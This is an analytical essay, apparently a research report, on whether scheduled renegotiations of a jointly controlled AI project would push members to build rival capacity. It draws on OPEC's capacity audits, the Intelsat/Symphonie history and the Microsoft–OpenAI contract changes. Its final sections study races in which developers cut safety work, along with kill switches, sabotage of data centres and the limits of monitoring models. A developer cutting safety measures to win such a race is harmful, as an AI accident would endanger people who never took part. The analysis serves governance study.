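The UAE had long disputed its quota. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, recalls that the International Energy Agency, where he then worked, found the UAE producing well above its quota in 2019, which the UAE denied. The UAE's national oil company was investing heavily in new capacity. In 2021 a disagreement with Saudi Arabia forced OPEC+ to adjourn a meeting, and in 2024 the UAE's quota rose by 300,000 barrels a day.

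When the UAE left, its quota was about 3.45 million barrels a day, only 71% of the 4.85 million that Bousso had given as its capacity a few months earlier. Yet the audit was meant to help countries in this position, so the UAE was leaving just as it had the prospect of a higher baseline. It may have left because even the new rule would have required it to leave some of its oil in the ground, whereas outside the group it could sell as much as it could pump. A settlement can follow capacity very closely and still fail to keep a member whose outside option is better than its share.

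But politics may have mattered as much as oil. Atkinson also mentions the UAE's disagreements with Saudi Arabia over Sudan and Yemen, competition between the two countries to be the region's commercial hub, and the UAE's closer ties with the United States. The UAE announced its exit weeks into the war that the US and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. The war severely disrupted oil exports from the Gulf.

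MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that the UAE pumped 3.917 million barrels a day in September 2026, according to figures OPEC compiles from outside sources. That was 470,000 more than its old quota would have allowed. The International Energy Agency's estimate was higher still, and the UAE's national oil company disputed the data. One analyst thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped, while another mostly credited the country's willingness to take risks in wartime to restart exports before its neighbours did.

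### Iraq disputes its measurement

OPEC+ had planned to use the audit to help set 2027 production targets at its meeting on 29 November 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that the audit's preliminary figure for Iraq's capacity was 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq argued that this was too low and had warned that it might leave if its quota didn't rise. Kazakhstan also disputed its result.

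Iraq wanted the group to recognise about 6 million barrels a day, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Seeks Recognition of About Six Million Barrels a Day* (2026). A year earlier, Bousso had described 6 million as the capacity Iraq hoped to reach by 2028, about a million more than it had at the time. So Iraq may have been asking the group to count capacity it had not yet built. That would be different from inventing capacity, especially since the auditors were supposed to consider planned projects. But the definition covers only what a country can produce within 90 days, which would exclude most of a plan for 2028.

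Even Iraq's current production was in dispute. *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push* (Scott, 2026) described a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between the output Iraq reported and independent measurements. Anyone assessing how much more Iraq could produce would first have to establish its current output.

The ministers postponed the decision. Members that wanted more talks with the consultants have until the end of March 2027 to hold them, and the group intends to decide on 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. Existing production targets stay in place for at least the first quarter. The next yearly audit should begin in March 2027 under the original timetable, so the members may still be arguing about the first one when it starts.

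On 30 November, a day after the meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. Lee (2026), in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*, reported on 2 December that the oil ministry had since denied considering either suspension or withdrawal. The ministry called the disagreement over capacity purely technical. A country can say that and still be bargaining, because a capacity figure that determines its quota is worth a great deal of money.

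Iraq's objection has already led the group to keep its old targets instead of adopting a baseline that Iraq considered too low. If the old shares stayed in force during the talks, a principal could stall a reset in the same way, without building anything or leaving the agreement.

The war makes it hard to tell how much of this came from the capacity rule. Fighting had restricted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and the ministers cited market conditions and uncertainty as reasons for waiting. Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy, quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), expected the group to enter 2027 producing more than 2 million barrels a day below its quotas. A larger quota has little immediate value to a country that can't ship what it is already allowed to sell. The war also distorts measurement. Iran's baseline was to come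 from its production in three months of 2026 that turned out to be wartime, so it could reflect damage and blocked exports more than Iran's normal capacity.

Iraq was producing below its quota in September but still fought over its baseline, presumably with the years after the war in mind. This is some evidence that governments care about measurements that will determine their future shares, even when those shares bring them little now. There is no evidence yet on whether the audits make governments build more capacity than they otherwise would.

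### How far AI capacity resembles cement and oil

Kilns and oil wells produce goods people want, and they mainly help their owner do without the cartel. A member can also use them to hurt its partners by flooding the market, but this reduces its own income too. Chips and data centres outside a shared AI are similar. The cement case suggests that their peacetime uses would not prevent overbuilding. The Norwegian firms sold all their surplus cement abroad, and the export revenue made the next kiln easier to justify. These cases provide little evidence about how many weapons a principal would build.

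The incentive could also differ greatly in strength. A Norwegian firm knew that an extra 1% of total capacity would bring it an extra 1% of domestic sales. Unless a treaty adopted a similar formula, principals would have to bargain over what their capacity was worth, and in the Aberdeen experiment people gained less from a strong position than theory predicted. A capacity formula for AI might therefore lead to more building than open negotiation would, even if it shortened the talks.

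Leaving a shared AI would also be harder than leaving an oil cartel. The UAE kept its oilfields when it left and could sell the same crude to the same customers the next day. A principal that left a shared AI might keep only the chips and models it had built for itself. If these were far inferior to the shared AI, it would have little reason to leave, and its threats to leave would not be very credible. If it wanted the option of leaving at a later reset, it would have to start building a substitute while still a member.

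## A case history: the scheduled renegotiation of Intelsat

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build a communications satellite together. Both already belonged to Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first worldwide network of such satellites, and its members were due to renegotiate their terms in less than two years. Intelsat is the closest precedent for a reset, because its members jointly owned a strategic technology and had agreed at the start to revise how they controlled it. Forethought proposes it as a model for sharing AGI. The Franco-German satellite is the obvious case for testing whether the renegotiation gave members a reason to build capacity of their own.

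### Temporary terms

In 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. Its diplomats wrote in the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* that their bargaining power might well be at its peak in the first years, while they had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. They expected the Europeans to ask for assurances about Intelsat's permanent structure in return for letting Comsat, a private American corporation that Congress had set up in 1962, run the temporary one.

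European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system but gave up the idea because they didn't have the technology. They could still negotiate as a bloc, which took almost no resources compared with building a satellite. Comsat wanted to deal with each country separately, but in March 1964 the Europeans replied that they were determined to negotiate together. The US insisted that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans.

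The interim agreements of August 1964 gave the US 60.1% of the votes. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico therefore raised the American share. New members could receive up to 17% of the votes in total, which would reduce the founders' votes in proportion. Forethought gives the guaranteed American minimum as 50.5%, but reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

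Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US's votes plus another 12.5%, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the US could outvote a united Europe on those decisions by waiting 60 days.

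In return, the US promised to negotiate definitive agreements later and to let every member help shape policy under them. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then. The US tried to make the interim period as long as possible. It cared most about the early decisions anyway, particularly which kind of satellite to use.

### The talks of 1969 to 1971

The talks opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later led the US delegation, said its first head had thought one conference would be enough (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*). The talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, the members agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. The old shares applied until then, so the US kept its majority for four years after the talks began.

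| Term | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40%, whatever its use |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition under Comsat until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a review by Intelsat |

The 40% limit applied to votes, not ownership. Washburn recalled that when the members agreed on the limit, the US still had over half of both the ownership and the use of the system. The US therefore gave up its voting majority without having to give up the matching part of its investment.

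A country that wanted a separate system had to submit it to Intelsat's board. The board would advise an assembly, in which each country had one vote, on whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". After a long argument, the negotiators decided not to penalize members for ignoring the assembly's findings. Under the agreement, a member could therefore go ahead against Intelsat's advice, but in the early 1970s it would have needed an American rocket.

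### What the Europeans built

France and Germany merged their national satellite programmes into a joint project called Symphonie. They split the costs and contracts equally, though Belgium later took a 4% share. They planned the first launch for late 1969, the year the Intelsat talks were to begin.

They were far from ready by then. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) found that the programme's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million and that the launch had slipped to mid-1973. The equal split of contracts caused some of the delay, since the partners repeatedly had to reassign work to keep the shares equal. They also had to reduce the number of transmitting antennas from three to two, because the European rocket meant to carry the satellite could lift only 400 pounds into the required orbit. The rocket was still in development, and its earlier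 version had failed to put a payload into orbit.

Symphonie would have been a weak substitute for Intelsat even if it had been on time. It could relay two television channels, whereas the Intelsat satellite about to enter service at the end of 1970 could relay 12.

A larger European programme started later. In July 1970 European ministers agreed to aim for a regional satellite system by 1978–1980, at an estimated cost of about $450 million, but they released only about $5 million for preliminary work. Russo (1994), in *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)*, explains that one purpose was to enable European industry to compete for work on later satellites, including Intelsat's fifth generation. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) approved the programme in December 1971. By then Intelsat's members had agreed to allow regional systems, so most of the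 programme's spending came too late to influence the terms.

### The American hold on launches

The US government had a policy on helping other countries with communications satellites before Symphonie existed. Bundy (1965) circulated the first version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, in September 1965. Rostow (1967) sent out the revised text, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, a month after the Franco-German agreement. The revised text allowed the US to refuse rockets, launches and critical satellite technology to any country that would use them in a way inconsistent with a single global system.

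Officials understood how useful this was for the coming talks. In two November 1968 memos from the White House telecommunications office, *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley and O'Connell (1968) advised against promising anyone a launch before the conference without protection for Intelsat. They included Canada because France would immediately ask for the same treatment for Symphonie. O'Connell considered launches the only area in which the US could protect its commitments to Intelsat.

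Control over launches was threat capacity that the US already had. It could keep its partners' outside options low without building anything more.

In October 1968 NASA replied favourably to the request to launch Symphonie, but only as an experimental satellite. A French official told the American embassy in Paris that he regretted how narrowly the US defined "experimental", since the definition seemed to exclude even regular government traffic.

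The argument then became linked to a negotiation over space funding. The US wanted Europe to help pay for the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings, and in 1970 it offered to launch European satellites on that condition. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told Comsat's president in January 1971 that he would prefer Europe to drop its own rocket and put the money into the American programme. The US would guarantee a launch for a regional system only if two thirds of Intelsat's assembly approved the system. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the US opposed it.

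Some American officials thought this went too far. According to NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), an August memo, two of them called a later version of the terms a "blatant U.S. veto" and wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own soil. In September, four months after Intelsat's members had agreed on their text, the US dropped the link to the post-Apollo programme and agreed in principle to sell rockets. It also told the Europeans that it would expect to support the sample system they had shown it.

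Symphonie itself still flew under restrictions. After the European rocket failed, France and Germany turned to the US, which agreed in June 1974 to launch the two satellites (State Department, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, 1974). They went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. NASA's contract limited them to experimental and humanitarian uses, which, according to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, "sank the dream of a competitor for INTELSAT".

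### Was Symphonie meant to improve Europe's terms?

The CIA came closest to saying so when it judged that France especially had "almost certainly" seen Symphonie as a way to gain political leverage and prestige in dealing with the superpowers and with poorer countries over space communications. It also thought the sponsors wanted to keep Europe from ending up with a minor role in Intelsat. A French history of the project by AAAR (2014) likewise presents Symphonie as an example of the regional networks France encouraged to counter American dominance of Intelsat.

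The planned launch date fits this explanation, because a working satellite in late 1969 would have strengthened Europe's bargaining position in the talks. But the first Intelsat satellite, which entered service in 1965, had already shown that the business could be profitable. That is enough to explain why the French and German governments wanted satellites of their own two years later. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* traces Symphonie back further, to the Franco-German treaty of 1963, signed before Intelsat existed.

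"Leverage" is also the CIA's inference about foreign governments' motives, and the agency put their wish to catch up with American aerospace technology first. Neither the CIA's study, which is only partly declassified, nor the embassy's telegram reports a French or German official saying that the satellite was meant to win better terms. French officials gave the embassy so many possible uses for Symphonie, from educational programmes for Quebec to television links within Europe, that the embassy doubted France had decided what the satellite was for.

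The officials said unofficially that they saw Symphonie as the first step towards a working system and would press for a permanent charter that allowed such systems. By their account, France wanted better terms so that it could use its satellites, which is almost the reverse of building satellites to get better terms. But a government could easily have had both aims.

France and Germany's conduct after the talks also counts against a purely tactical motive. They had little left to gain from Intelsat's charter once the members had agreed on it in May 1971, and the definitive agreements were meant to be permanent. Yet they kept paying for their satellite for another three years and accepted launch terms that ruled out commercial use. They still had industrial reasons to continue, although governments sometimes finish projects because they have already spent so much on them.

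They may also have gained work from Intelsat. The CIA thought they hoped that proven skill would win their firms more Intelsat contracts. Companies outside the US received none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. The CIA saw the increase as some evidence that skill was winning contracts, but the other members were also pressing Intelsat to spread its contracts more widely.

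The evidence doesn't show how much the coming renegotiation influenced the decision to build Symphonie. Industrial policy and prestige would have been enough to justify the project, and the talks may have made it more attractive, particularly to France.

### Why the United States lost votes

The American share fell by about 20 percentage points, from 60.1% to 40%. Growth in membership explains up to half of that. Under the 1964 formula, each new member's votes reduced everyone else's, which could take the US down to 50.5% without any renegotiation. Intelsat had about 18 founding members, 69 when the talks began and 79 when they ended.

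The cap cut the American share of the votes by at least another ten points. By October 1967 the US was proposing that no member should cast more than half of the votes, so the talks mainly had to settle the difference between 50% and 40%. Even without the cap, growing use by other countries might eventually have lowered the American share, since votes were to be based on use.

The promise of 1964 made some concession likely but did not fix its size. The US had accepted from the start that the permanent terms would be less favourable to it. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a paper on the US position, proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present". Washburn thought Comsat accepted a smaller role because it saw membership growing and knew the organisation had to change. He didn't mention European satellites as a reason, though he was speaking 14 years later about a deal he had helped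 to make, and may have remembered it as smoother than it was.

European capacity probably mattered most for the rule on regional systems. The CIA reported that members had accepted such systems under growing pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan. Even for this rule, a planned satellite seems to have given the Europeans enough leverage. In November 1968, only a month after France and Germany had chosen a contractor, Comsat's negotiator recommended voting for a European proposal on regional systems. O'Malley wanted the US to vote against it, partly because he feared that looser rules would help the Soviet Union set up a rival network.

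These causes are hard to separate completely. The US made its promise in 1964 partly because everyone expected Europe to catch up, so European capacity influenced the bargain before Europe had much of it. For Cold War reasons, the US also wanted as many countries as possible in its system, which made it more willing to offer terms they would accept.

The voting formula gave members no reward for building satellites. Suppose Europe accounts for 30 of every 100 calls Intelsat carries and the US for 50. If Europe moves ten of its calls to its own satellite, its share of Intelsat's traffic falls from 30% to 22%, and the American share rises to 56%. A member that built and used a rival system would therefore lose votes. The German coal cartel, by contrast, gave members more votes for every mine they opened. Europe could benefit from its capacity only by using it to change the formula or the cap,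 and it had one opportunity to do so.

### Was the money wasted?

Symphonie cost well over $100 million and never carried commercial traffic. If France and Germany had built it only to influence the talks, most of that money would have been wasted, apart from whatever their engineers learned. If they would have built it anyway, the only waste was the extra money they spent because of the renegotiation, and nobody has a figure for that.

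The engineers did learn a great deal from Symphonie, whose builders included companies that later became part of Airbus. Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, in 1979, and a regional satellite organisation, Eutelsat, was operating by 1982. But Russo also credits ESRO's scientific satellites and the national space programmes of the 1960s with building Europe's industrial skills, so much of the industry might have developed without Symphonie.

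It was also unclear at the time whether a European space industry was worth its price. Studies by the national post and telephone administrations found that a regional satellite system would hardly pay for itself, because cables and ground links could carry most European calls. Defenders of the single global system added that a subsidised regional network would take traffic from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs. In the long run, Europe gained a second supplier of rockets and satellites, and other countries gained an alternative to the US.

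The American restrictions may have increased the duplication. France had argued all along that Europe could not have a credible space policy without its own rockets, while Britain considered them too expensive. Having to ask NASA for permission to use Symphonie commercially, and not getting it, would have made the French argument more convincing. If so, the US gave its partners a stronger reason to build a separate system by using its control over launches to protect the shared one. A principal that cut off chips to keep its partners dependent on a shared AI could have the same effect.

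### What one renegotiation can show

Intelsat shows that a dominant member can keep a promise to renegotiate and accept less than half of the votes. How much the scheduled talks increased European spending is unknown, because there was no similar organization without scheduled talks to compare it with. The Soviet Union, a rough comparison, stayed outside and had no votes to gain, but it still launched its first communications satellite in 1965 and set up its own network in 1971. Large states evidently had reasons besides votes to build such systems.

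The incentive could be stronger with AI. The US did not depend on its partners' technology in 1964, but as Forethought points out, it now relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Some partners would therefore have threat capacity before signing. They might demand better terms at the start, leaving less for a reset to correct, or they might protect that capacity because they knew they would need it again.

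The time needed to build capacity could matter even more. Symphonie took seven and a half years from agreement to orbit and was launched long after the negotiation ended, so it was never a working alternative during the talks. MacAskill's plan would allow up to five years between the arrival of AGI and the definitive agreement. A principal that could build a data centre or train a competing model within that time would have a usable alternative when the talks began, and a better reason to pay for one than France and Germany had.

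## Evidence from AI companies and states

Nobody has yet renegotiated the goals of a jointly controlled AI, but the conduct of AI companies and states can show what threats principals could make at a reset and how quickly they could build the capacity to carry them out.

### The threats MacAskill expects

MacAskill lists threats that other countries could make at the founding of an AGI project to persuade the US not to build AGI alone. Most would work just as well when shares are reset later. The chip-supplying countries could refuse to sell the US advanced chips or the lithography machines needed to make them, or could supply China instead. Others could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, launch cyber attacks or bomb data centres. They could also start their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners to catch up.

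He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little by joining. That reasoning is weaker at a reset, when the other members might ask the US to give up its majority. They would then need to show that they could carry out their threats, which costs more than making them.

Forethought's draft treaty would close one route to threat capacity by restricting large training runs. Members could train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations (FLOP) only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model could not automate much AI research. The table compares this restriction with the main threats.

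| Threat | What a member would need beforehand | Would the ban prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips or lithography machines | Factories that its partners can't replace | No |
| Closing markets or recalling researchers | Very little | No |
| Cyber attacks or strikes on data centres | Cyber units or missiles | No |
| Buying up chips | Money | No |
| A rival AGI programme | Chips, researchers and trained models | Only training above the threshold |

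A member could therefore fill its data centres with chips without breaking the treaty. Membership even includes the right to buy the most advanced chips.

MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding member to have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, so that the US can't seize the centres. The switches would give each member threat capacity that it didn't have to build. But equal access would not make the members equally strong, because a member with a good AI of its own would lose the least from a shutdown, so its threat to use the switch would be the easiest to believe. This gives members another reason to build reserve AIs.

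### Microsoft and OpenAI

The nearest thing to a real case is the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies renegotiated in October 2025 and again in April 2026. It covers money, computing and access to OpenAI's models, but Microsoft has no vote on the models' goals.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, and the old contract left each company dependent on the other. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train. The next table combines their account with the terms OpenAI (2025, 2026) published. An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

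| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft developing AGI without OpenAI | Barred | Allowed, with limits on computing if it used OpenAI's technology | Allowed |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI, with access to models until 2032 | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
| OpenAI buying computing elsewhere | Microsoft had first refusal | Free to do so, after ordering another $250 billion from Microsoft | Free to do so |
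| OpenAI selling API access through other clouds | No | Only to US national security customers | Yes |

Microsoft had started work on a substitute for OpenAI's models before the first renegotiation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told Goldman and Kahn that a "self-sufficiency effort" had been under way for about a year, while the company was also trying to extend its deal with OpenAI. The results were modest. According to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, which it unveiled two months before the October agreement, on roughly 15,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for a version of Grok.

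Microsoft did most of the building afterwards. It formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features. In August and September it ran 16,000 newer chips for 38 days to produce MAI-Base-2. According to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026), Suleyman told staff that this model beat the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the computing, but the claim came without public benchmarks.

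A public figure less favorable to Microsoft followed in November. Its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Suleyman put this "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8 (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). Microsoft was still behind, though by much less than a year earlier.

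Microsoft developed its best capacity too late for it to have won either set of terms. It built only after getting permission to, which is the reverse of arming before a renegotiation. OpenAI's case fits the theory better. It already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses when Microsoft agreed to let it sell everything on any cloud, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. But those deals may just have made the old restriction impractical. OpenAI also saw the restriction as an obstacle to its business with corporate customers, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, and that alone would be a reason to want it removed.

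Microsoft also had ordinary reasons. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity", since the company keeps the money it would otherwise pay a supplier. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* also argues that every business has to assume that a model it depends on could disappear. Ehsan thinks that MAI-Base-2 limits OpenAI's bargaining power as well. These motives are hard to separate even in principle, because insurance against losing a partner's model gives a company an outside option, whatever its intent.

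Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, by which time both companies will need new terms or have to manage without them. If Microsoft's spending on its own models jumped as that date approached, and spending by competitors with no such contract didn't, that would be much stronger evidence than the two renegotiations have produced.

The October agreement tied several rights to the arrival of AGI, which an expert panel would have to verify. The companies dropped that clause six months later, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of technological progress. The expert committee in MacAskill's Forethought draft would face the same question as the panel, and the members would have at least as much reason to dispute the answer.

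Renegotiation removed the cap on Microsoft's models, and it could also remove a ban on outside training. The ban might not restrain much in the meantime. The chips behind MAI-Base-2 could have done only about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 38 days, even running nonstop at their full rated speed and on a generous reading of how Microsoft counts chips. That is roughly half of what the draft would let a member do without asking anyone. The project could lower the threshold as methods improved, but members training just beneath it would have a reason to object.

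### How fast capacity can change

France and Germany took seven and a half years to put the Symphonie satellite into orbit. AI capacity can change much faster, and the pace seems to be increasing. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

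METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the doubled rate lasted, five years between resets would bring as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace, and the balance of power at signing would poorly predict the balance at the reset.

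The ranking of the leading AI companies can change within weeks. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on a capability index run by the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic had set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If shares had been reset using this index, the two companies would have counted as equal in late October but not on 11 November. Principals might therefore rush to release a model before the measurement, even if it wasn't ready.

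Followers aren't far behind either. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Even so, in a controlled test by Epoch, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

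A principal that left a shared AI could download an open model of this kind the same day and pay only to run it. That improves everyone's outside option without any arming, and it reduces what a principal gains by training its own model. This advantage might not last under MacAskill's plan. If the ban held and most large countries joined, nobody outside the project would be training the next generation of open models, and the existing ones would fall further behind each year.

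Computing is much less evenly spread than skill. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the US and about 10% to China. That leaves 18% for all other countries, including the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan. If a reset divided the founders' votes in proportion to computing, the US would have at least 80% of them. Its partners would do better to insist on a broader measure, or to rely on threats that don't need computing, such as a Dutch threat to withhold lithography machines.

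### Why the sprint comes late

Epoch estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If a principal's purchases grew at that pace for the five years before a reset, about 60% of its capacity at the reset would have come from the last twelve months, and less than 2% from the first twelve.

Falling prices strengthen the case for waiting. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch report that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. A principal that cares only about its strength on the day of the talks would do best to buy shortly beforehand. Buying late also leaves its partners little time to respond. In the basic contest model, each side sees what the other spends and adjusts, but a partner that discovers a training run two months before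 the talks may have no spare chips to respond with.

A principal can leave only part of this work until shortly before a renegotiation. MAI-Base-2 took 38 days of computing, but Suleyman had been at Microsoft since March 2024, and in late 2025 he still expected the company to need several years to be fully at the frontier. Data centres need sites and electricity, and every principal would be trying to buy from the same chipmakers at the same time. If AI speeds up AI research, the advantage of starting research early also compounds, unlike the advantage of stocking up on chips early. Most likely, a principal would probably keep a research team going throughout and add a burst of computing at the end, which only principals with a large AI industry could manage.

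Partners would have trouble detecting a build-up in advance. A tank has few peaceful uses, but an owner can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a rival model the next, so counting chips does not show what the owner intends. The earlier calculation for dual-use capacity suggested that useful by-products could greatly reduce the waste from arming, but they also give every principal an innocent explanation for a build-up.

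Even counting chips is difficult. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, more than four times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2.

Inspecting the models may not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Although Anthropic cooperated with METR's staff, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A principal facing a reset would have the same reason to keep such evidence from its partners, and would also want to surprise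 them.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

The estimates of waste so far count only resources. A sprint outside the shared project could also be dangerous, because a principal in a hurry can save time on safety work, and an accident with its AI could hurt partners who never sprinted. MacAskill's list includes cutting corners as a threat. One of the main benefits he expects from an international project is enough of a lead to slow down at critical moments, perhaps for a few months at a time. A member's private model three months behind the project's would use up that lead.

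*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this worry formally. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case every team gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or how much they mind losing.

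Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the rival tries to overtake whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at exactly Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the chance is 40%.

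The principal that finishes second at a reset would usually get a smaller share rather than nothing. The model can be adapted to this, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose the fixed shares are equal, the threat weight λ is 0.2 and the leader wins the contest outright. The principal that is ahead on the day then gets 60% of the AI's value and its partner gets 40%. Losing is worth two thirds as much as winning, so e is one third. With the same lead of 0.3, safety rises to 0.9 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 10%. This alone might justify a low threat weight, even if it saved little money.

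Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If e = 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. If the teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because closely matched teams cut safety almost to nothing. With nine teams, it would be 90%. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on audits, since the principals would learn from an audit before a reset exactly how close their capabilities were.

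In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, by contrast, the firms can stop in time only if each quickly sees that the other has stopped. The two results concern different kinds of information, since a firm has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is just behind, but reason to stop when it learns that the rival has stopped. If both results are right, inspectors would do more good by confirming that outside training had stopped than by ranking the principals' models.

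*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which unsafe teams risk setbacks and punishment. When the race could be won quickly, teams that ignored safety did better, but society was worse off. In longer races, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. A rush in the last months before a reset looks much more like the short race, even if the members have been partners for years.

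Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They point out that customers, courts and regulators also give companies reasons to be careful, and that rivals cooperate more easily when they trust each other and each gains from the other's success. Members of a shared AI should trust each other more, and gain more from each other's success, than competing companies do. But a reset puts future shares back in dispute, so members are least sure of gaining from their partners' success when they are most tempted to sprint.

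Another possible restraint is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project, first with cyber attacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. This threat might discourage an open sprint but would do little against one that nobody noticed in time. Every principal would also have to maintain the means of sabotage, and having those means could raise its share at the reset.

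In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies all report how well their models predict text and agree not to pass certain scores until safety monitoring catches up. Microsoft responded by publishing its score, 0.819. Publishing scores lets every company see how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge is dangerous by itself, so the proposal's effect on safety would depend largely on whether the companies also accepted the limits.

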